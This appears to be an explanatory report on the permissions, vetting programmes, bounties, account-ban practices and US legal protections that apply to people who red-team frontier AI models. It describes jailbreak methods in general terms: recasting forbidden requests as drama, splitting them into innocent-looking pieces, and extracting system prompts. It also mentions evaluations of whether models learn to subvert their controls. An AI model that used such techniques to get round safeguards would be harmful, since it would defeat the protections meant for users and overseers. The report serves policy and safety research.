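# Who may test frontier AI models for safety failures: permission, vetting and legal protection

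## What does it mean to have permission to test an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time. Examples include Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. A single such model can write software, draft a letter and answer a medical question. People usually use a model as part of a system, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat window. Developers normally keep the model on their own or a partner's computers and require users to open an account, so they can monitor use and block people. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download the model and test it in private, mostly without needing the developer's permission.

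Safeguards are measures developers use to block or limit harmful use of their models. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on what users type, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, such as a request for weapon instructions rewritten as dialogue in a play. The term "safety failure" is broader and covers any model behaviour that causes or enables harm, as well as any safeguard that does not stop what it should. A model telling a user with chest pain that they don't need a doctor is a safety failure, even if the user didn't jailbreak it.

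Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The term comes from computer security, where a red team is a group with authority to imitate an attack on an organisation (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). AI researchers use the term without requiring that authority, so it now includes outsiders who test a released model with or without the developer's consent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that people had also come to equate AI red teaming with typing prompts into a finished model, which is about all that someone without inside access can try.

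### Why a test can look like an attack

The most direct way for a tester to find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent is to ask it, and to rephrase the request if it refuses. Someone planning to poison people would do the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a milder example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or an attacker who wants to break into it. The company acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have created friction for good-faith work.

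The two people differ in their purpose and in what they do with the answer, and the text of the request shows neither. Yet the usual definition of good faith depends on both. The US Justice Department's 2022 definition of good-faith security research is based on the purpose of the access, the care taken to avoid harm, and whether the researcher uses the results mainly to promote security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend this definition to AI and include attempts to draw out behaviour that a developer's usage policy (its rules on what users may do with a model) normally forbids. Much AI safety testing therefore cannot be done without breaking these rules, and the developer may respond by closing the account or suing.

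A developer can look beyond a single request to the account's history or its owner's identity. A credential is any evidence the developer accepts as a reason to trust a tester, such as a verified passport, an employer, a certificate or a record of past findings. Credentials help, but they are only indirect evidence about the request, because they establish who is asking and what that person has done before.

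### Four permissions

A tester who claims to have permission may mean any of four things.

| Permission | What the tester gains | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | No lawsuit or prosecution over the test | The developer and any other affected company, each for its own claims; prosecutors and legislatures for the criminal law |
| Account protection | No suspension or ban over the test | The company that runs the account |
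| Relaxed safeguards | Fewer refusals and blocked requests | The developer |
| Deeper access | Unreleased models, internal records, conversations with staff | The developer, by agreement or because a law obliges it |

A legal safe harbour is a promise of legal protection to good-faith testers who keep to stated conditions. A company that makes this promise can give up only its own claims. HackerOne, a platform that runs bug-reporting programmes for other organisations, describes a safe harbour as a statement that researchers will face no legal action "from that organization". GitHub, which hosts software code, also promises not to report good-faith violations to the police, and it obtains a commitment not to sue from any other affected company before sharing the substance of a report with that company. Prosecutors make their own decisions. Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy they should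 not charge good-faith security research, but in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

A company that promises not to sue researchers could still end a project by closing the account it depends on. Longpre and colleagues call a promise not to do this a technical safe harbour. They report that companies have suspended good-faith researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They also argue that the fear of suspension extends well beyond those suspended, because researchers need the same accounts for other work. They base this claim on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, which are better evidence that the fear exists than of how much research it prevents.

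Relaxed safeguards are a technical setting on an account. Developers usually grant them through tiered vetting, loosening safeguards further for applicants who supply stronger evidence and accept stricter controls. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for people who do security work. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to approved users, and the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI likewise holds its trusted users to its usage policies. An approved tester could therefore lose the account over a request that the model answered.

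Deeper access has several levels. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations evaluate early versions of some models before release. Research-access programmes give chosen researchers credits, models or something more. The deepest access goes to embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal systems, models or staff under an agreement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk to employees. In October, Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did so because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, some of which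 would help malicious actors or competitors.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI to find out, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting the controls on them. Nobody could settle that question from an ordinary account. The agreement limits their access, and Apollo Research secured the right to explain those limits in public.

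### Testing a model and testing with a model

The term "red team" now appears on schemes that have little to do with finding failures in AI. The middle tier of Anthropic's programme, Red Team Access, is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owners' permission. They may use Claude to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a weakness) and to carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks on a network or application). Claude is the tool in this work rather than the system being tested. The programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, and others, such as those on biology, remain in every tier. Admission therefore doesn't help a researcher find out whether Claude gives dangerous medical advice or whether its biology safeguards hold. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is also aimed at defending software.

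A developer can release the same model under both kinds of permission. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to companies including US Bank and the security firm Zscaler so that they could strengthen their defences. It also gave the model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards. Counting both groups as "approved red teamers" would greatly overstate how many outsiders may look for safety failures in the model, because the companies were using it to test their own defences.

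The line blurs in practice. A security firm that uses a model every day will notice when it misbehaves, but that is different from having permission to look for failures. Many products also build ordinary software around a model, so a thorough test has to cover both.

### The precedent in software security

Software companies faced a version of this problem long before AI companies did. Outsiders who found security holes in their products, including academics, sometimes received legal threats. Over roughly thirty years, the field settled on a set of practices. A company publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, setting out what outsiders may test and how to report what they find. It may also offer a bug bounty, a payment for valid reports. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and goes public only after the vendor has had time to fix the fault. A public catalogue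 called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists known faults, and a credit there gives a tester a record that strangers can check. Many disclosure policies include a legal safe harbour. HackerOne lists the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors and the US Postal Service among the organisations that offer one.

These habits developed around a fairly narrow idea of what can go wrong. The glossary of *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, meaning that someone can read data they should not see, alter it or knock the service out. It uses a separate term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside what the designers intended. If a chatbot encourages a user with an eating disorder to fast, no data has leaked and nobody has gained unauthorised access, so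 a security team that receives the report may reasonably reply that it is not a security matter.

The legal promises have the same gap. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the researchers behind the safe-harbour proposal, said that AI safety research lacked protections comparable to those for research on traditional software. The following January, HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbour for AI research, separate from its traditional one, that covers unintended outputs and safety bypasses, among other things. An organisation on the platform can adopt either promise without the other. New programmes get the traditional one by default but have to switch on the AI one. So a tester might be protected when probing a company's login page but not when jailbreaking the chatbot on the same website.

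AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. CSET points out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shape a machine-learning model, which makes its weaknesses harder to identify precisely. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of inputs altered to fool a model, known as adversarial examples. Researchers have studied them in image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress, whereas a small code change often fixes a software vulnerability. The paper acknowledges that this is a difference of degree, since Spectre, a class of faults in modern processors, has no general fix either. Still, coordinated disclosure relies on the expectation that a fix will come. When none is likely, the finder and the developer have to agree on some other date for publication, and the developer always has a reason to prefer a later one.

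The same jailbreak can work on models from several developers. Consent from one developer does not cover tests on the others' models, so a tester who wants to know how many models are affected may have to ask each developer. Sinha and colleagues expect AI disclosures to need longer timelines and involve more parties, especially when a model's weights are public.

Sinha and colleagues nonetheless want AI red teaming to become a branch of security red teaming, because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it, and security testers already have formal rules of engagement. In the literature review they cite, none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the testers and the owner agree what a test may touch. Academics may go through this stage without writing it up, though its absence from the papers fits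 the complaint of Longpre and colleagues that researchers cannot tell which tests companies will accept. Opponents of a merger favour separate disclosure centres and bounties for AI, with their own rules. The security model seems to fit best where an adversary attacks a product, and poorly where an ordinary user receives harmful advice. Even Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists or sociologists for such cases.

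### Three testers

Three invented testers, all acting in good faith, need different things.

An unaffiliated researcher who has reported software faults through bug bounties for eight years, and has several CVE credits, wants to learn whether a frontier model's safeguards fail when a forbidden request is split into small, innocent-looking pieces. The record is a real credential, but it comes from another kind of work, and the researcher has no employer or university lawyer to call if something goes wrong. Under Anthropic's programme, an individual can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which makes defensive security work easier but does not permit jailbreaking Claude. Legal protection would help, but protection from account bans matters more from day to day, since one ban could end the project.

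The second tester is a penetration-testing firm with six staff. It wants a frontier model to help it write exploits for authorised tests, so it needs relaxed safeguards. An online shop has also hired the firm to attack the shop's new customer-service assistant, which runs on a frontier model. The shop can consent to an attack on its own software, but it cannot waive the model developer's usage policy. A contract that would be enough for any other product may therefore give the firm only part of the permission it needs.

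The third is a university group that studies harmful advice to vulnerable users. Its members write to a model as a teenager who has stopped eating or a man who is thinking about suicide, and psychologists grade the replies over thousands of conversations. The university could apply to Anthropic's programme as an organisation, but approval would relax only cyber safeguards, which don't obstruct this research. The group's messages may look to an automated monitor like those of a person in danger or of someone trying to extract forbidden content. The group needs account protection for the length of the study, and it has no security hole to report. If it can get deeper access, it also needs the developer's records of how the model has answered real people in distress.

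## What do developers let outsiders test?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the developer of Grok) all forbid users to get around a model's safeguards without permission. Some give researchers free credits or pay outsiders to attack their models, but the credits do not protect a researcher's account, and the paid work covers only a few kinds of failure.

### The rules in force

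Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, including through a cloud provider or reseller. Users may not intentionally bypass the guardrails, for instance by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". SpaceXSI (2026) prohibits jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a model will read), except by members of an "official Red Team" or anyone with its written consent.

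Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits circumventing safety filters, but Google may make exceptions on several grounds, including science. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers whose plans would violate the Llama rules to email a detailed request.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain the broadest ban. They prohibit circumventing OpenAI's safeguards and, as a separate item, "unsolicited safety testing".

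| Developer | What it forbids | How a tester might get permission |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intentionally bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaking | Prior authorisation from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Circumventing safeguards; unsolicited safety testing | A case-by-case exception for a specific partner |
| Google | Circumventing safety filters, for example by manipulating the model into breaking Google's policies | An exception on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or because the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm |
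| Meta (Llama 4) | Intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures | A detailed request by email |
| SpaceXSI | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, prompt injection; circumventing safeguards | A place on an official red team, or written consent |

OpenAI does not define unsolicited safety testing. In a passage about training rival models, the same policies allow research, model evaluation and benchmarking. A researcher who measures how often a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine is running a benchmark, and arguably also an unsolicited safety test. The rule on unsolicited testing might be aimed only at people who attack the safeguards, but the ban on circumvention already covers them, so the rule presumably covers other testing too.

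Researchers will find it hard to plan on getting an exception. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what it wants to do, which safeguards would apply and what it promises about compliance. Each exception covers only that partner and that use. OpenAI's only example is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Google's grounds for an exception are more generous to academics, but its policy gives no procedure for claiming one, so a researcher may learn whether a project qualifies only after Google has objected to it.

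A researcher who buys access to Google's models through its cloud business may face a stricter rule. The October 2025 version of Google's cloud policy barred customers from testing services to find limitations or vulnerabilities unless their agreement expressly allowed it.

Meta's ban is a licence term, but Llama 4's weights are public, so Meta has no account to close and little chance of noticing a breach unless the tester publishes. The Llama rules do not settle what testers may do with models offered through Meta's own Model API, which has separate terms. Meta last updated those terms in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies.

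### Breaking the rules without a jailbreak

A tester can break a usage policy just by asking a question. Anthropic forbids users to solicit methods of suicide or request methods of purging. The university group, writing as a teenager who has stopped eating, might have to ask for such methods to learn whether Claude refuses. OpenAI prohibits using its services to promote or facilitate self-harm and disordered eating. Whether a question asked to check a refusal "facilitates" anything is open to argument, but automated monitoring will not take that argument into account.

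The group would also have difficulty testing ChatGPT, because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern individual accounts, prohibit extracting output automatically. To collect thousands of conversations, the group would need to use the API, which lets programs send requests to a model and is covered by OpenAI's business terms. But a teenager would use the ChatGPT app, which adds its own instructions and filters to the model, so a study through the API could miss failures in the app or report failures that the app would have prevented.

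If the online shop's assistant runs on Claude, Anthropic permits the penetration-testing firm to test the security of the shop's computer system with the owner's authorisation, but only Anthropic can authorise jailbreaking.

If the shop had built its assistant on Grok, its own contract could also oblige it to suspend the testers it had hired. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses requires a customer to hold its users to rules at least as protective of SpaceXSI as the company's own. The shop would have to forbid its assistant's users to jailbreak it and cut off anyone who did so if SpaceXSI reasonably asked.

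Developers' rules still apply to researchers who reach models through an intermediary. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through a single account, requires customers to get its approval before red teaming. Since November, OpenAI has also required services that give third parties direct access to its models to get OpenAI's approval. A researcher who uses an intermediary to compare models may therefore need the intermediary's permission as well as the developers'.

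### Reports are welcome, searches are not

Companies want to hear about failures. Anthropic's usage policy gives an email address for reporting harmful, biased or inaccurate outputs. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), written for people who find security holes, gives the same address for jailbreaks and states that the company welcomes such reports. But that policy's scope excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of a model's responses.

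A researcher may report a jailbreak to Anthropic but cannot rely on the disclosure policy as permission to look for one. The policy's legal promise covers only research that follows the policy, so it does not cover adversarial testing of the model.

There is a reasonable case for handling security flaws separately from harmful model outputs. A security team checks a report of stolen data differently from a report of bad advice, and a company that authorised everyone to jailbreak its models could no longer use jailbreaking as a sign of misuse. But the arrangement favours accidental discoveries over systematic ones. A researcher who tries two hundred variations of a prompt to find out how often an alarming answer appears has probably broken several rules, even though the resulting report is far more useful than one from a user who saw the answer once by accident and broke none.

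### Research-access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both run schemes that give researchers free use of their models. OpenAI describes its scheme in its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is for work on AI safety and alignment (getting models to pursue the aims people intend). Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* still directed alignment researchers to the program in June 2026. Anthropic's AI for Science programme mostly supports biology and other natural sciences, but its help page also answers a direct question from red teamers.

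| | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Anthropic AI for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Researchers with an active affiliation to a university or research organisation; nonprofits that do research | AI safety and alignment researchers | Scientists, with a focus on biology and life sciences |
| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | Free API credits | Up to $50,000 per project |
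| Models | Public models | Public models | Public models |
| Timing | Quarterly review, then about 4–6 weeks | Monthly review | Monthly review |
| Exempt from the usage policy? | No | Apparently not | No |

On the AI for Science page, Anthropic answered a question from an imagined team that wanted to make sure its account would not be flagged while deliberately red teaming. Anthropic said that such research "plays a crucial role in improving AI safety" but that participants are not exempt from the usage policy, because it needs to keep the programme sustainable. In 2025, Anthropic's page for the External Researcher Access Program had matching language, so the same rule very likely applies to the researchers who most need an exemption.

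Anthropic added that its staff act when an organisation's rate of violations reaches a threshold. A business that sends a million requests can include a few hundred bad ones and still have a low rate. A red team that sends a thousand requests, most of them designed to provoke a forbidden answer, would have a very high rate from the first day. Anthropic also advises large research groups to set up a single account and share its credits among their members. This makes budgeting easier, but a suspension would stop everyone's work at once.

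OpenAI's position is similar. Its application page lists topics it would like to fund, including how people could misuse its systems, what red-teaming approaches might help, and how models behave under adversarial inputs. But OpenAI also tells applicants there that they are still bound by its usage policies, and it does not explain whether accepting a red-teaming proposal makes the resulting tests "solicited". A careful applicant would ask for written confirmation that it does before starting.

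The sums are modest for safety work. A thousand dollars will pay for many short exchanges with a cheap model, but a study that runs a frontier model as an agent, with long tasks and repeated trials, could use it up quickly. Anthropic now offers fifty times as much for a single science project, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. That gives an idea of what a larger grant looks like, but it doesn't show that either company values safety research less, because the two grants fund different kinds of research.

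OpenAI is also slow. It reviews proposals in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants get credits about four to six weeks later. Someone who applies just after a review could wait more than four months. Anthropic decides on the first Monday of each month, though its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* mentioned thousands of applications a month. Anthropic's process was more personal two years ago. According to its *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, researchers emailed a short plan with links to their profiles and previous work, and could expect a reply within a few business days.

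Researchers can still pay for an ordinary account during either delay. The programmes remove a cost, which matters to students and small nonprofits, and OpenAI is particularly interested in applicants with limited resources. But the programmes do little about permission to test. Unaffiliated bug hunters can't get even the financial help from OpenAI, because applicants must belong to an institution, and a researcher who changes university has to apply again.

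None of the three programmes gives access to unreleased models. Anthropic reserves access to its own for a very small number of partners that test models before release.

### Bounties and recruited testers

Testers who want explicit permission to jailbreak a model usually have to join a bounty, a competition or a team that the developer has chosen. Bounties for jailbreaks are fairly new. Anthropic announced one in 2024 with rewards of up to $15,000. Its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that earlier bounties had not focused on jailbreaks and that many specifically excluded them. Experienced security researchers could apply to join Anthropic's bounty. A flaw that nobody could repeat, such as a model producing credit card details once, would not qualify.

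The next year's bounty was narrower and paid more. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that consistently gets past the safeguards on many topics. Participants tested a safeguard system that Anthropic had not yet released, looking for jailbreaks that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The program started with researchers from the 2024 bounty.

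Suppose the unaffiliated researcher had joined the bounty and found that Claude would answer a forbidden question about fraud when asked it in innocent-looking pieces. This would be a safety failure, but the bounty was not designed to pay for it.

OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* covers safety problems but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI also runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers apply when one opens. In the public programme, OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Requiring a specific fix excludes much of what a psychologist would report. For example, being too agreeable when someone is delusional is a serious failure in a model, but there may be no single change that fixes it.

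Keeping a bounty narrow directs money and attention to the failures that could kill the most people. Sellitto acknowledged that all deployed models were "jailbreakable to some extent". A company that paid for every jailbreak would keep receiving reports about swearing and rude jokes, and would have fewer people free to read reports about nerve agents. But a narrow bounty also means that the developer decides in advance which failures are important enough to look for.

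Some contests admit far more people. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes one that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which Anthropic let outsiders attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers. This contest, too, was about weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and four teams shared $55,000. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs public competitions in which people attack models from several developers for prizes. Open contests require far fewer credentials than private bounties, but entrants have permission to attack only the models the organiser has chosen, and only for the chosen tasks. That permission does not cover testing the same model later through an ordinary account.

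OpenAI also recruits people directly. It set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023 to bring in experts from many fields, and it pays members for the projects they join. Confidentiality agreements cover some of that work and can keep findings from the public. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers outside the network to apply to test its next frontier models before release.

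In 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Fellowship with a monthly stipend, mentorship, computing support and API credits. The company asked for references but said it would prioritize research ability over specific credentials, which should help people without a conventional academic career. Unlike embedded assessors, fellows get no access to internal systems.

Anthropic hires outside help for subjects other than weapons and hacking. Its *Voluntary commitments* describes what it calls policy vulnerability testing, in which external experts and Anthropic staff examine a range of topics from the usage policy. The university group's work on eating disorders and suicide would fit well there, but it would have to be Anthropic's project. A group that wants to choose its own questions and publish whatever it finds may not want that.

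### When a developer closes an account

Anthropic says that a blocked request does not by itself indicate a violation. If it suspects one, it can warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes both automated detection and human review. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and repeated ones can lead to restrictions on its AI products or on the whole Google account. Many people also keep their email and documents in that account, so a researcher would be wise to use a separate one.

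OpenAI can act on wider grounds. Under its terms, it may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke the rules or that the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. A tester who followed the policy exactly could still lose access on the second ground.

SpaceXSI promises its business customers in writing at least two business days to correct a problem before it suspends them for a material breach. This protection does not cover repeated material violations, which is unfortunate for red teamers, who need repetition to find out whether a failure is reliable. SpaceXSI can also block particular inputs or outputs without notice, and customers still owe fees during a suspension.

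Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept appeals. In the FAQ for its research programme, OpenAI tells researchers who think their research led to a ban to appeal through its help centre if they believe the decision was a mistake. An appeal works best for someone whom a classifier flagged by mistake. It is much less useful to someone who did jailbreak the model, even for good reasons, because the company's decision was correct under its own rules.

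The best-known ban of a tester is Midjourney's ban of Reid Southen, a film concept artist. Around the end of 2023, Southen showed that the company's image generator would produce images very close to frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again after he opened another account and published more results. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described this in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024, and Southen later co-authored the safe-harbour proposal by Longpre and colleagues.

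His case is good evidence that a company can ban someone who publishes embarrassing findings. It is weaker evidence about frontier language models, because the failure concerned copyright and Midjourney is a much smaller company. A tester who copied his method on Anthropic's models today would also break the company's rules, which forbid anyone to get around a ban with a new or existing account and forbid other users to lend the banned person access. A colleague who helped to finish the experiments by lending access would put their own account at risk.

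It is not known how often researchers have their accounts banned. Anthropic publishes totals for the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the decisions it reverses, but these totals do not show how many of the people were researchers. The number of reversals is also a poor measure of mistakes, because some people who are wrongly banned never appeal, and a researcher who broke the rules in good faith may lose an appeal without Anthropic having made an error by its own standards. A developer could easily collect better data by asking on the appeal form whether the account was being used for safety research, and publishing how many people say yes.

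### What has changed since 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared how leading developers gave researchers access, enforced their rules and handled appeals. They raised researchers' fear of suspension as a concern. They also argued that company research programmes were an inadequate substitute for independent access, because they represented too little of the research community, were underfunded and were not independent of the companies' interests.

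Some of the rules have since become more permissive. In December 2024 Google added the language that allows exceptions for academic and journalistic work, among other purposes, although *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* said that the update did not change how the company enforced its rules. Sellitto said that many bounties excluded jailbreaking, but paying for it is now an established, though narrow, practice at Anthropic and OpenAI.

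Other changes have made permission more formal. In January 2025, xAI let people circumvent safeguards with its "official blessing", but SpaceXSI now requires written consent. Written consent is harder to obtain than an informal blessing, but a tester can show it if the company later objects.

The complaint about independence has been partly answered for data about real use, which was not the focus of the 2024 proposal. In 2026 Anthropic let a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR analyse roughly 250,000 Claude conversations with a tool designed to protect users' privacy. Each group chose its own questions. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, the contract let the company review the work only for privacy, information that could help people break its usage policy, its own confidential information and accuracy. The university group would learn a great deal from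 access like this, because it could see how Claude answers people who are actually in distress without having to provoke any responses itself. But Anthropic chose the three partners, and an outsider cannot get the same data by opening an account.

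## What legal risk does an independent tester run?

In the United States, a tester who jailbreaks a model without permission by typing prompts into their own account breaks the developer's rules and very likely breaches a contract. They probably don't violate federal hacking law or the copyright law against breaking digital locks. Testing whether an image model will produce sexual images of children carries a much greater risk, because making or possessing such an image can itself be a crime.

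As far as is publicly known, no developer has sued a good-faith tester for jailbreaking a language model, and no prosecutor has charged one. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (December 2024) reported that developers had suspended accounts but had never gone to court to enforce their terms of use. That month, Microsoft sued a group over AI safeguards under hacking and copyright law, but it accused the group of using stolen customer credentials to reach its AI services and selling the access to others. A court could rule against the group without deciding how the law applies to a researcher with a valid account. Predictions about researchers therefore depend mostly on the wording of the laws and on cases about other uses of computers.

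### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, in 1986. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the Act targeted "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files", and its basic structure has not changed since. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access one has, and it lets some victims sue. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) count close to a dozen grounds of liability and find no exemption for research.

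For years, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms was enough to violate the Act. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that a researcher who tested a system in a way its terms did not allow might violate the Act, depending on where in the country the case was heard.

The Supreme Court removed much of this risk in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing access a person already has.

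A tester with an account has permission to send prompts, and a model's refusal is hard to see as a separate barrier to access. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* gives the example of a model that refuses to write a password-cracking tool but agrees when the user claims to be teaching a cybersecurity class. The user has not stolen a password or disabled any code, and the paper concludes that calling this hacking would be a stretch. It takes the same view of retraining a downloadable model to remove its safeguards, because the developer has already handed over the whole model.

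In Van Buren, the Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract term can too. A developer might therefore argue that a contractual ban on safety testing makes testers' access unauthorized, although the Court rejected a similar argument in that case.

The risk also depends on what the model can access. If the unaffiliated researcher persuades the online shop's assistant to reveal another customer's orders, the researcher has obtained data they never had permission to see, and a prosecutor could much more easily call this unauthorised access. The penetration-testing firm could lawfully do the same, because the shop hired it to try. A test that overloads a service until it fails is also risky, because the Act separately forbids intentionally damaging a computer.

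### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

The Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research applies to charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It defines such research as testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Dangerous advice from a model is a safety problem for users, but it is doubtful that it counts as a security flaw.

The copyright exemption for security research, discussed below, uses almost the same words. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, argued that biased or discriminatory output could count as a security flaw under that exemption. The Copyright Office declined to adopt this reading, partly because nobody had followed the procedure for expanding the exemption. The Justice Department's computer crime section also wrote to the Copyright Office that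 year to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. The letter suggests that the section has little interest in prosecuting such research, but does not rule out prosecution.

Another part of the 2022 policy may be more useful to the university group that studies harmful advice. The department said that a federal charge requires more than breaking a website's terms, for example by exaggerating on a dating profile or using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them. This applies whether or not the work concerns security, so a psychologist who poses as a teenager who has stopped eating when writing to a chatbot could rely on it without having to call bad advice a vulnerability.

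The policy is only guidance to federal prosecutors. The department can change it, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. It does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws, or a company that sues. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler still think the risk of federal prosecution has fallen.

### Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act

Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. AI services contain copyrighted software, so researchers worried that a court might treat a login page, a rate limit (a cap on how quickly a user can send requests) or a safeguard as such a measure.

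Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions for lawful uses that section 1201 obstructs. Supporters must show by a "preponderance of the evidence" that the conditions for an exemption exist (Federal Register, 2024). In the cycle that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, an industry coalition called the Hacking Policy Council, and academics, some of whom co-wrote the safe-harbour proposal, supported a broader version. It would have covered research into discrimination, sexual imagery and other harmful outputs. The proposal became Class 4 of the proceeding.

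Opponents, including film and software groups, objected that such an exemption might apply to "any computer under the sun". They also argued that companies' terms of service were the real obstacle. Hacking Policy Council (2024) and the academics, who supported the exemption, acknowledged that terms of service are not a technological measure, and asked the Office to say so explicitly if the techniques they described fell outside the law.

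The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) went through the testing techniques one by one and recommended no exemption, mainly because the Office thought researchers didn't need one.

| Technique | Does it violate section 1201? | The Office's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | No | A user who gives a valid password has not bypassed the login system |
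| Spacing out requests to stay within a rate limit | Probably not | The user is complying with the limit |
| Switching internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | Probably not, though there was little evidence to go on | The limit does not control access to a copyrighted work |
| Jailbreaking with prompts | Probably not | The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |
| Retraining a model so that its safeguards weaken | Probably not | Safety training does not control access, and harmless retraining can weaken it too |
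| Breaking into a login system | It could | Password systems are a classic form of access control |

The Office concluded that an exemption would not help, because a company could still close the researcher's account. It also worried that an exemption might imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the Office's recommendation in full, so researchers did not get the exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Office's statement that researchers' usual methods were probably lawful under section 1201.

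That statement is an agency's opinion, which a court could reject, and the Office added about new accounts, "This is not an approval of this conduct." NTIA, which had supported an exemption, disagreed with the Office about one kind of jailbreak. It thought that tricking a model into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer puts before the user's text, would circumvent a technological measure. A tester who extracts those instructions therefore has more reason to worry than one who extracts bad medical advice.

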